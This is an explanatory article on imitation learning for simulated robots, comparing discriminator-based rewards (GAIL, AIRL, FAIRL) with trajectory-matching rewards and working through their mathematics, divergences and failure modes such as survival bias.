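# Discriminator rewards and trajectory-matching rewards in imitation learning

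## What an imitation reward is

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, learns a behaviour from recordings of an expert. The expert may be a person, a hand-written program or another trained system. Researchers also call it "learning from demonstration" or "apprenticeship learning", as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

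An imitation reward is a number that rises as a learner's behaviour gets closer to an expert's. Imitation learning methods need one when the learner practises by trial and error instead of copying the expert's choices directly. A discriminator reward comes from a classifier that is trained alongside the learner to tell its behaviour from the expert's. A matching reward explicitly measures the distance between the learner's behaviour and a recording of the expert. Most work on both concerns robots and animated characters, though researchers have also applied them to language models.

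### A walker and a recorded gait

Suppose we have a two-legged walker in a physics simulator and a motion-capture recording of a person walking. The walker's state at each moment consists of the angles and velocities of its joints and the orientation of its trunk. Its action is typically a torque at each joint or a target angle for a low-level controller to track. The simulator then computes the walker's state a fraction of a second later.

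The walker's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In practice, this is a neural network that maps the state to probabilities over actions. A rollout is one run of the policy, from the starting pose until the walker falls or time runs out. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) writes a rollout as the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

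Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. After each action the walker receives a reward r, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the walker which torque was correct. The algorithm simply makes actions more likely when they lead to high totals.

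Algorithms differ in which rollouts they learn from. On-policy algorithms use only data from the current policy and discard it after each update. Off-policy algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from what earlier versions of the policy did. Reusing data reduces the amount of simulation needed, but if the reward function has changed since the walker took a step, the reward stored with that step is out of date.

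An engineer can write a workable reward by hand for a simple body. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, argue that as bodies gain joints, undirected exploration becomes inefficient and hand-shaped rewards become brittle. A recording of the desired motion can then guide learning.

Such a recording is called a demonstration, and it may or may not include the expert's actions. When a person steers a robot with a joystick, the log includes every command. Motion capture records only poses, not torques, and a person's muscle forces would not fit the walker's motors anyway. Terminology varies between papers. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reserves "learning from demonstration" for data with actions, whereas Li and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for methods that build a reward from states alone.

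### Why copying the expert's actions drifts

If the recording includes actions, perhaps because it comes from another controller that already walks well in the same body, the simplest method is behaviour cloning, which needs no reward or rollouts. It trains a network to predict the expert's action from each recorded state. For continuous actions such as torques, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted action and the expert's. For discrete actions, it is −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to the expert's action a in state s.

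When the cloned policy runs, at some step it pushes slightly too hard and the trunk tips two degrees further than the expert's ever did. The recording has no example of how to recover from that lean, so the network's next action is close to arbitrary. That action tips the walker even further from the recorded states, and the network's actions get worse. A skilled expert can make this problem harder, because the recording will contain few or no recoveries if the expert rarely or never stumbles.

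Covariate shift is the mismatch between training on the expert's states and testing on the learner's. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) identifies it as the cause of compounding error, in which the learner's mistakes build up. As *Physical AI* (2026) explains, a low prediction error on the recorded data therefore does not guarantee that the robot will succeed when it acts for itself.

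How fast the damage grows depends on the task. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy problem with a cliff, where one wrong action drops the learner into a state it can never leave. If a cloned policy slips with probability ε at each of T steps, the expected loss is roughly εT²/2 steps, because a slip at the start spoils the whole task and a slip halfway spoils half of it. With one slip in 10,000 steps, a 100-step task loses about half a step on average and a 200-step task loses about two, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. Swamy and colleagues proved that this quadratic growth is the worst case for learners that see only the expert's states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition that the learner cannot get back on track after a mistake.

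Errors can be even worse when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recordings can make errors in execution that exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own. In a simulation they built to be hard, sending no command eventually did better than the cloned policy.

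This result has exceptions, which cover much of modern robotics. Policies that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") and diffusion policies, which sample actions from a generative model, drifted less in the same simulation. In theory, cloning also avoids drift if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Drift is still a serious risk of cloning, especially when the demonstrations are few and tidy.

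### Practising under an imitation reward

One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that Santana describes in detail. The learner runs its own policy, the expert labels every state the learner reached with the correct action, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. This works if the expert is available to label new states and can name the right action for a half-fallen walker, but the person in the motion-capture suit meets neither condition.

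The other remedy is practice. The walker repeatedly runs its policy in the simulator, an imitation reward scores what happened, and reinforcement learning updates the policy. The reward doesn't specify how to correct the two-degree lean, but across many rollouts the walker tries different torques from leans like that one. Some torques bring it back to poses that resemble the gait, so it keeps collecting reward, while others make it fall and collect little. The walker learns to recover because its own rollouts include the missing states.

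Swamy and colleagues showed that if the learner matches the expert on its own rollouts to within ε per step, under every reward function in the class considered, its total shortfall is at most 2εT, which grows in proportion to the task length T rather than to T². This ε measures the mismatch over the learner's whole rollouts, including each step spent at the bottom of the cliff, whereas the ε in cloning measures mistakes in states the expert visited. The learner has to practise until this larger quantity is small, and the theorem does not guarantee that this will be quick.

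Experiments support the advantage, though not on every task. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the discriminator reward known as GAIL and compared it with cloning on simulated control tasks. On a humanoid body, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while the GAIL learner, which practised, matched the expert with every dataset size tested. On Reacher, a short arm-reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

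*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) compared cloning with a matching reward on a real robot arm, using one human demonstration for each of 14 manipulation tasks. Cloning succeeded in 36.1% of trials on average. An hour of practice under the matching reward raised that to 90.1%. The practice started from the cloned policy and kept it close to the demonstration early on. The trials began from varied arm positions, but each demonstration began from only one, so the test depended heavily on handling positions absent from the demonstration, an ability that cloning lacks.

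Practice also removes the need for recorded actions. An imitation reward only has to compare things that appear in both the recording and the rollout, such as poses, and the walker learns through practice which torques produce them. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) applied this idea to a discriminator, using transitions (pairs of consecutive states) instead of state-action pairs. Burnwal and colleagues point out that this also allows the expert to have different dynamics from the learner. A slow robot cannot reproduce a fast robot's motion moment by moment, but it can aim to visit the same states in similar proportions.

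### Occupancy measures, and the order they leave out

"Similar proportions" has an exact form. The occupancy measure of a policy π records how often it visits each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon define it as

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

A policy's occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted, multiplied by the probability that the policy picks action a in that state. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, the policy's expected discounted total is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with equal occupancy measures therefore earn equal totals under every such reward. Researchers also use versions that count only states, or transitions between states.

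Counting only how often a policy visits each state can lose the order of the visits. For example, one policy might make the walker stand, lean left, then lean right, while another makes it stand, lean right, then lean left. Ignoring discounting, each policy spends a third of its time in each pose, so their state occupancies are identical, and a reward that scores one pose at a time gives both the same total.

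| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Share of time in each pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | stand | lean left | lean right | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second policy | stand | lean right | lean left | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Adding actions distinguishes the two policies, because the first pushes left from standing and the second pushes right. Ho and Ermon rely on a general theorem that, among policies that depend only on the current state, exactly one has any given state-action occupancy measure. Transitions also distinguish the policies here, without requiring recorded actions, because only the first policy ever goes from standing to leaning left.

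A reward that matches frames without regard to order can give the same score to a forward walk and the same walk in reverse. This happens if the state holds joint angles but no velocities, because both walks then pass through identical poses. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang et al., 2025) constructs a grid-world case in which a learner that goes round the wrong way earns exactly as much under such a reward as one that goes round correctly.

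### Two ways to score imitation

A discriminator reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish samples of the demonstrations from samples of the walker's rollouts. The walker earns a high reward when the classifier labels its motion as the expert's. As the walker improves, the classifier retrains on the new rollouts, so the reward is non-stationary, meaning that the same stride can earn a different reward later in training.

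A trajectory-matching reward is computed from a hand-designed measure of distance from the demonstration. A common form is r = exp(−αd), where d is the distance and α sets how strict the reward is. With α = 2, a perfect match earns 1, a distance of 0.5 earns 0.37, and a distance of 2 earns 0.02. At moderate values of α, the learner gets partial credit for being close, but as α grows, the reward approaches all or nothing. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a driving policy to stay near an expert's path.

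Computing the distance also requires choosing which frames to compare. A tracking reward compares the walker at each moment with the demonstration at the same moment, as in DeepMimic, a 2018 system for animating simulated characters. An alignment reward first matches rollout frames to demonstration frames, often by optimal transport, a technique for pairing up two collections so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. If the walker sets off half a second late and then walks perfectly, a tracking reward penalizes it in frame after frame. An alignment reward can pair each stride with its counterpart and largely ignore the delay. This freedom in pairing also let Huey's learner go round backwards without penalty.

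*Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations* (2023) treats trajectory-matching rewards as stationary because they involve no classifier that has to keep learning. The formula itself is fixed, but when the input is camera images, it usually measures distances between features that a neural network extracts from them. If that network is still learning, the reward changes with it. Haldar and colleagues used a slowly updated copy of their image network to limit this effect.

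Authors have several names for this contrast. Li and colleagues use "GAN-based" and "feature-based", where GAN stands for generative adversarial network, the source of the discriminator idea. *Booster Lab* (2026), on humanoid robots, keeps those labels. Haldar and colleagues use "adversarial IRL" and "trajectory-matching IRL", where IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from observed behaviour. The two pairs do not mean exactly the same thing, since "feature-based" in Li's survey mostly means tracking, while trajectory matching in *Watch and Match* means alignment by optimal transport. "Feature-based" is also slightly misleading because, as Li and colleagues stress, someone must also choose which features the discriminator sees.

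### What a method costs

Any comparison of the two rewards has to consider several resources, because a method can use little of one and a lot of another. Ho and Ermon's learner needed few demonstrations, but it used about as many environment steps (single actions in the simulator) as training the expert on the task's true reward had. That many steps is practical in a fast simulator, but the robot arm in *Watch and Match* took only about 6,000 steps in an hour of practice.

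Tuning takes people's time, which learning curves seldom show. According to *Booster Lab*, accurate tracking often depends on careful retargeting (fitting a human's motion to a robot's proportions), the choice of features, timing alignment and the weights of the reward terms. Discriminators don't need explicit weights, but Li and colleagues warn that the scale of each input acts as a hidden weight, and that a discriminator can overfit if its input is too rich.

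Some training runs fail outright. The discriminator may separate expert from learner so easily that its reward stops guiding the walker (saturation), or the walker may settle on a few of the demonstrated behaviours and ignore the rest (mode collapse). If only half the runs produce a usable gait, getting one takes two runs on average, however quickly the successful runs learn.

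## How a discriminator learns to tell expert from learner

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates between training two neural networks, the policy and the discriminator. The discriminator, D, takes a state-action pair and outputs the probability that it came from the expert rather than the learner. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the underlying idea of training a network to produce realistic data by setting it against a classifier.

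Some older imitation methods compared the learner with the expert on a fixed list of features, such as average forward speed. Ho and Ermon tested two of these methods against GAIL. Both mostly came close to the expert on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but on a simulated four-legged ant they did worse than a policy that chose actions at random. Two behaviours can match on every listed average and still look quite different, whereas a classifier can learn to use any difference in its inputs.

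### One round of training

GAIL repeats four steps:

1. The current policy runs in the simulator, and the algorithm records the state-action pairs from its rollouts.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step on a mixture of these pairs, with label 0, and pairs from the demonstrations, with label 1.
3. The updated discriminator scores every pair in the new rollouts, and a formula converts each score into a reward.
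4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to raise its total reward, and the next round starts with fresh rollouts.

In the second step, the discriminator's weights move so as to increase

E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_learner[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ].

This is the standard cross-entropy objective for a two-way classifier. An expert pair that scores 0.9 contributes log 0.9 = −0.11, while one that scores 0.1 contributes log 0.1 = −2.30, so the objective penalizes confident mistakes far more than mild doubt. The policy is trained to lower the same quantity. It cannot change the first term, because the demonstrations are fixed, but it can lower the second by visiting pairs where D is high.

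Papers differ on whether D is the probability that a pair is the expert's or the learner's. Ho and Ermon use the learner's, the reverse of the convention here, and Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) warn in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that other work does the same. Copying a reward formula from one convention into code that uses the other will reward the walker for looking unlike the expert.

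Ho and Ermon used two small networks in their experiments, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. They updated the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one step because estimates of the best direction are noisy. They describe the discriminator as a local cost function, which indicates how to adjust the current policy. After each adjustment, the algorithm collects new rollouts and trains the discriminator again.

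### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the expert visits some pair with frequency p and the learner visits it with frequency q. These are the two occupancy measures at that pair, scaled so that each sums to 1. If the algorithm draws equally many samples from both sources, the pair's contribution to the objective is

p log D + q log(1 − D).

The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives the optimal discriminator,

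D* = p / (p + q).

Dividing D* by 1 − D* cancels their shared denominator and leaves the density ratio p/q. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the network computes the logarithm of this ratio directly, as its logit, which is the raw output before the final function maps it to the range from 0 to 1.

Take an environment with only three state-action pairs:

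| Pair | Expert frequency | Learner frequency | D* | Density ratio | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The discriminator gives A a high score because the expert visits it three times as often as the learner does, and gives C a low score because the learner visits it five times as often as the expert does. A policy update that raises the total reward shifts the learner's visits from C towards A, which brings them closer to the expert's.

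The objective also measures how far apart the two behaviours are overall. With the values of D* in the table, it is −1.14. If the frequencies were identical, the best discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere, and the objective would be −log 4, or −1.39. The difference of 0.25 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, in the form Ho and Ermon use. This divergence is zero when the two match and 1.39 when they have no pair in common. A policy trained against an optimal discriminator therefore minimises its divergence from the expert.

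Real training differs from this picture in several ways. A walker's joint angles are continuous, so it almost never visits the same pair twice, and the frequencies become densities that the network must estimate from scattered samples. Ho and Ermon point out that exactly matching a finite recording would forbid the learner from ever visiting a pair outside it. But a neural network tends to give similar scores to similar inputs, so a stride close to a recorded one can still score well. The discriminator also takes only a small step per round, so it is never quite optimal, whereas the convergence result that Chirra and colleagues cite assumes an optimal discriminator in every round.

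The learner's samples may come from past policies as well as the current one. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices, got the best results when they drew the discriminator's learner samples from as large a replay buffer as possible. With such a buffer, q is the average behaviour of many past policies, so the logit estimates a slightly different ratio from the one in the theory.

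### Why the score depends on the learner

Because D* depends on q, it describes the expert relative to the current learner. Suppose the policy updates overshoot and the learner now visits A, B and C with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The optimal scores become 0.46, 0.60 and 0.50. The expert still visits A most often, but A's score has fallen from 0.75 to the lowest of the three because the learner now visits it slightly too often. C's score has risen from 0.17 to 0.50, although the expert visits it as rarely as before.

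This is useful for imitation because the scores continue to reflect any remaining mismatch between learner and expert. Once the learner's frequencies equal the expert's, however, D* is 0.5 at every pair they visit. A and C then have the same score, even though the expert chooses A six times as often, so the discriminator's output does not indicate which behaviour is good. The objective has no term for pairs that neither expert nor learner visits, so the output there depends on how the network extrapolates.

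*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that the converged discriminator cannot train a policy from scratch, so an engineer can't save it and use it as a fixed reward for a new walker. An untrained walker would mostly visit states where the final discriminator's scores mean little, and even if it reached the expert's states, the discriminator would rate them all 0.5.

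Forgetting makes the problem worse. According to *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020), adversarial methods tend to learn rewards that explain behaviour only near the current policy, because the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. For example, once the walker has stopped falling over, its new rollouts contain no falls, and later updates to the discriminator can raise the low score it used to give them.

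The drift also affects the reinforcement learning algorithm. Many such algorithms estimate the long-run value of each state from past rewards, and *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) notes that those rewards may have come from a quite different version of the reward network. The paper partly fixes this by rescaling the rewards after each discriminator update to keep their mean and spread constant, but the ranking of behaviours still changes.

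### Recovering the expert's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to find the reward the expert was pursuing. If the walker later gets a new body or has to cross different ground, the old policy may fail, but an engineer can use that reward to train a new one.

The two problems are closely related. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) starts from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which models the expert as producing a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)), where c(τ) is the trajectory's cost, the negative of its reward. The expert usually chooses low-cost trajectories, and a trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

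An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole expression p/(p + q). But a policy network outputs the probability of each action it takes, so in imitation learning part of q is already known. Finn and colleagues insert the learner's known probability into the formula and leave only the expert's part for the network to learn:

D(τ) = p̃(τ) / (p̃(τ) + q(τ)), with p̃(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,

where Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best p̃ is the expert's own distribution, whatever the learner is doing at the time. They proved that the gradients for training this discriminator are identical to those of guided cost learning, an existing algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning. GAIL does not use the learner's probabilities. Its network therefore mixes the expert's cost with the learner's current habits, and the cost cannot be separated out afterwards.

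Finn and colleagues reported no experiments with their method. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) implemented it and found that it worked poorly, because a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily and gives a noisy signal. On the ant task, the method scored 461, against 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. On a swimming task, it did no better than a random policy.

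Their own algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), applies the same idea to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

The network learns f, and the policy supplies π(a|s). To see the benefit, suppose A, B and C from the table are three actions in one state, so their frequencies are action probabilities. The best f is the logarithm of the expert's probability, which is −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. If the learner chooses A with probability 0.2, D for A is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, as before. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 for all three actions, but f does not change and still ranks A above B above C.

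### When the recovered reward transfers

In theory, a fixed f equals the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value. The advantage depends on what each action does in the training environment, so f is still not the expert's goal. If the wires in the walker's hips were crossed so that the command for "push left" pushed right, f would still give the old command a higher score.

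Different rewards can have the same best policy. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a long rollout, the bonus from each step cancels against the penalty in the next, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting state. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem that these "shaping" terms are the only changes to a reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown. Demonstrations from one environment cannot show whether a reward contains them. If a reward for state-action pairs does contain shaping, it will continue to favor actions based on where they led in the original environment, even after the dynamics change.

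AIRL tries to isolate the shaping by splitting f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g estimates the expert's reward, and h accounts for the shaping. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if both depend only on the state, the environment is deterministic, the expert is optimal, and training reaches its optimum.

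The states must also meet a connection condition called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in a single step, and chains of these links must join every pair of states. A walker that could only cycle from standing to leaning left to leaning right would not meet this condition. Each state would have only one successor, so value could move between g and h without changing f. Adding the option to stay put at each state would fix this.

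Fu and colleagues also proved that, when the true reward depends only on the state, a reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state. The guarantee does not cover an expert who wants to save effort, because that expert's reward also depends on the size of the torques.

The AIRL experiments followed the theory fairly closely. In a maze, the researchers learned a reward and then moved the wall to block the old route. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led a newly trained agent to the goal. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a healthy simulated ant, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant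 scored −59 in the damaged body.

Restricting AIRL's reward to states lowers its performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with actions in its reward and 892 without them, while GAIL scored 1,643. With actions included, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well across the ordinary imitation tasks.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the decomposability condition overly idealised and derive a necessary and sufficient condition for transfer from the rank of the environment's transition matrix minus the identity. In their analysis, the limits on transfer come from variance in the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than from AIRL itself. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)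 describes learning from several experts who pursue the same reward under different dynamics. This could suit a laboratory with several kinds of robot, but it needs more than the single recording our walker has.

AIRL's additions may not be worth using for plain imitation. Orsini and colleagues found that the shaping term made little difference and that the policy term significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with an off-policy algorithm. The formula uses the current policy's probabilities, while the stored actions came from older policies, which may explain the problem. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that the additions were meant for transfer, which they did not test.

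*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, includes a method that builds the discriminator from a frozen copy of the previous round's policy and a new policy that training can adjust. When this discriminator reaches its optimum, the adjustable policy is the best next policy, so the algorithm needs no reinforcement learning step, though it still needs rollouts. The method was competitive with common imitation methods on a variety of tasks.

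### Learning from states alone

Everything so far assumes recorded actions, which motion capture lacks. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* gives the discriminator transitions (s, s′) instead. The optimal discriminator has the same form, but p and q become the frequencies with which the expert and learner make each transition. AMP, a 2021 method for animated characters, also uses transitions as the discriminator's input.

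Transitions do not always show which action the expert took. If a knee is already pressed against its stop, a moderate torque and a strong one leave it in the same place, so the discriminator cannot tell which the expert applied. Several policies can therefore match the expert's transitions perfectly. This is harmless for most purposes because they all have the same effect on the world.

In simulated pendulum, hopping and walking tasks, the transition-based learner performed about as well as GAIL, which had the expert's actions. Other experiments in the same work used camera images, with the discriminator receiving three consecutive frames at a time because a single image does not show velocity. The image-based learner fell short of the expert, which had been trained on exact joint states. But it matched an agent that learned from images with the task's true reward, which suggests that the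 shortfall came from using images rather than from the imitation reward.

Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, also found that giving the discriminator actions as well as states did not help a simulated two-legged walker. They explain that in a deterministic simulator, with a motor at every joint, two successive states usually determine the action between them. Actions can even mislead the discriminator if the expert and learner have different bodies, because the same torque then produces different movements.

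Across the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues studied, including actions in the discriminator's input helped slightly on average, but leaving them out worked better with human demonstrations. The researchers suspect a mismatch in timing. The people took as long as they liked, while the learner always had exactly 200 steps, so it may have had to make the same movement at a different speed. The finding is tentative because they had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

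### How the inputs define imitation

A discriminator can detect only differences that appear in its input features, so the choice of features determines which of the learner's errors it can detect. Suppose A and C in the three-pair example have the same input features. The expert visits this combined category with frequency 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the learner with frequency 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Both visit B with frequency 0.3. The optimal discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 everywhere, as it would for a perfect imitation, although the learner does C five times as often as the expert.

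Sometimes the designer wants the discriminator to ignore certain differences between expert and learner. Merel and colleagues trained a three-segment robot arm to imitate a two-segment one. Because the two arms' joint angles do not correspond, the researchers gave the discriminator only the vector from the arm's tip to its target. The three-segment arm learned to move its tip as the two-segment arm did, but could bend differently.

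Merel and colleagues had more trouble with a humanoid body that had 56 powered joint angles, which they trained on less than 30 seconds of recorded walking. When the discriminator received all the joint angles and velocities, the humanoid walked poorly and its arms were jerky. They suggest that small errors in successive joints may add up between the torso and the hands. The walking improved dramatically when they instead gave the discriminator the body's overall velocity and rotation, along with vectors from the pelvis to the head, hands and feet. The humanoid could therefore learn a lifelike gait with fewer, better-chosen discriminator inputs. However, the improvement may not be due to those inputs alone, because they changed the policy's inputs at the same time and judged the quality by eye.

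Camera images can cause the opposite problem by containing too much information. If the demonstrations were all filmed in morning light and the rollouts in the afternoon, a discriminator could separate them perfectly by brightness, and the robot's movements would not affect the score. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, identified such spurious associations as a critical weakness of the approach. They constrained the discriminator's training to discourage it from relying on features irrelevant to the task. On robotic manipulation tasks with camera input and human demonstrations, their method clearly outperformed both standard GAIL and behaviour cloning.

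## Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

A discriminator outputs a probability, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward that it can add up over a rollout. Designers have several formulas for converting one into the other. Applied to the three state-action pairs from the earlier example, they give quite different rewards:

| Formula | Used in | A (D* = 0.75) | B (D* = 0.50) | C (D* = 0.17) | Possible values |
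|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | GAIL | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.18 | always positive |
| log D | GAIL variants | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.79 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | AIRL | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 | any number |
| −(p/q) · log(p/q) | FAIRL | −3.30 | 0 | 0.32 | at most 0.37 |

The density ratio p/q is 3 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C, so the learner visits A too rarely and C too often.

The first three formulas all rank A above B above C, but the gaps between them differ. Going from B to A adds 0.69 under −log(1 − D) and only 0.41 under log D, while going from C to B adds 0.51 under the first and 1.10 under the second. So −log(1 − D) mainly draws the learner towards behaviour it neglects, and log D mainly steers it away from behaviour it overdoes. AIRL's reward is the sum of the two, which equals the discriminator's logit.

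Papers differ on which reward formula GAIL uses. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives log D. Orsini and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues give −log(1 − D), which is equivalent to Ho and Ermon's formula after swapping their reversed labels.

### The divergence behind each formula

Each formula corresponds to a different measure of how far the learner is from the expert. The average logit over the learner's visits is the sum of q · log(p/q), which is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from learner to expert, called the reverse KL. The reverse KL is 0.59 in the example, and maximizing the average logit pushes it towards zero.

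FAIRL is a variant of AIRL that Ghasemipour and colleagues designed to minimize the forward KL divergence instead. When its reward is averaged over the learner's visits, the weighting by q cancels, leaving the negative of the sum of p · log(p/q), which is −0.50 in the example.

For the reward −log(1 − D), the measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the previous section, so a small shift of visits towards pairs with higher rewards lowers that divergence. Chirra and colleagues list log D under a divergence they don't name, which works out to twice the KL divergence from an equal mixture of learner and expert to the expert alone.

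All of these divergences are zero only when the two behaviours match, so the choice of divergence matters most when the learner can't match the expert exactly. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an expert who avoids a tree by turning left half the time and right half the time. Suppose the learner's policy can only produce one steering angle plus fixed noise. If it always goes left, its reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because the expert sometimes turns right and the learner never does. If it aims down the middle with enough noise to reach both sides, its forward KL is finite, but its reverse KL is infinite because it sometimes drives into the tree and the expert never does.

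Minimizing the reverse KL therefore tends to pick one of the expert's options (mode-seeking), while minimizing the forward KL tends to cover them all along with whatever lies between (mode-covering). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is finite in both cases, and Ke and colleagues found that minimizing it can be either mode-seeking or mode-covering. They listed every policy in two tiny problems, a choice among three actions and a 3 × 3 grid with an undesirable centre, and computed the divergences exactly. The best policy under the reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, but the best policies under the forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence mixed the routes and did things the expert avoided.

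This preference for a single option is useful for getting past a tree, but it is a drawback if the designer wants a character that can do everything the expert does.

Evidence from larger tasks is weaker. On six simulated control tasks, Ke and colleagues' reverse-KL learner beat GAIL on three and roughly tied on the others. But both learners had got stuck on their own, so the researchers mixed in the true task reward with a weight of 0.2. The demonstrations also showed only one way of doing each task, so the experiments did not test how the learners choose between modes.

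Ghasemipour and colleagues compared AIRL with FAIRL on tasks with four simulated bodies. With four demonstrations on the ant task, AIRL scored 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607, against 82 for behaviour cloning. Since behaviour cloning minimizes a forward KL, as FAIRL does, but only over actions in the expert's states, they concluded that methods that practise in the environment do better because they also match the expert's states, regardless of the KL's direction. They add that with enough tuning either AIRL or FAIRL could score higher than the other.

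FAIRL does need more careful tuning, and its row in the table suggests why. The learner produces A too rarely, yet A gets −3.30, while C, which it already produces too often, gets 0.32. The average reward is the negative forward KL, but a reinforcement learning update treats the reward for each pair as fixed, so the learner gains by moving from A to C, away from the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the shape of the reward as making the learner cover the rarer parts of the expert's behaviour first. In the much larger comparison by Orsini and colleagues, FAIRL did far worse than the other three formulas, mostly when they combined it with off-policy algorithms.

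### How the sign changes the length of an episode

The link between rewards and divergences assumes that all episodes have the same length, but in many tasks the length varies. A walker's episode usually ends when it falls, and an arm's may end when it reaches its target. The algorithm then implicitly gives zero reward for everything after the end, so the sign of the rewards before the end matters.

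Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.5 at every step, which says nothing about who is acting. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

| Episode length | Total under −log(1 − D) | Total under log D |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 13.9 | −13.9 |
| 100 steps | 69.3 | −69.3 |

The walker earns more by staying up for 100 steps under −log(1 − D), as its designer wants, but more by falling after 20 under log D. The positive reward, −log(1 − D), is harmful for an arm that should reach its target in 20 steps, because the arm earns more by hovering near the target for another 80 steps than by finishing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the incentive to prolong an episode survival bias and the incentive to end it early termination bias.

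Survival bias can look a lot like successful imitation. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated one-legged hopper with the reward −log(1 − D), but fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 instead of training it. Without any demonstrations, the hopper scored about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning did. A good score on a task like this is therefore poor evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

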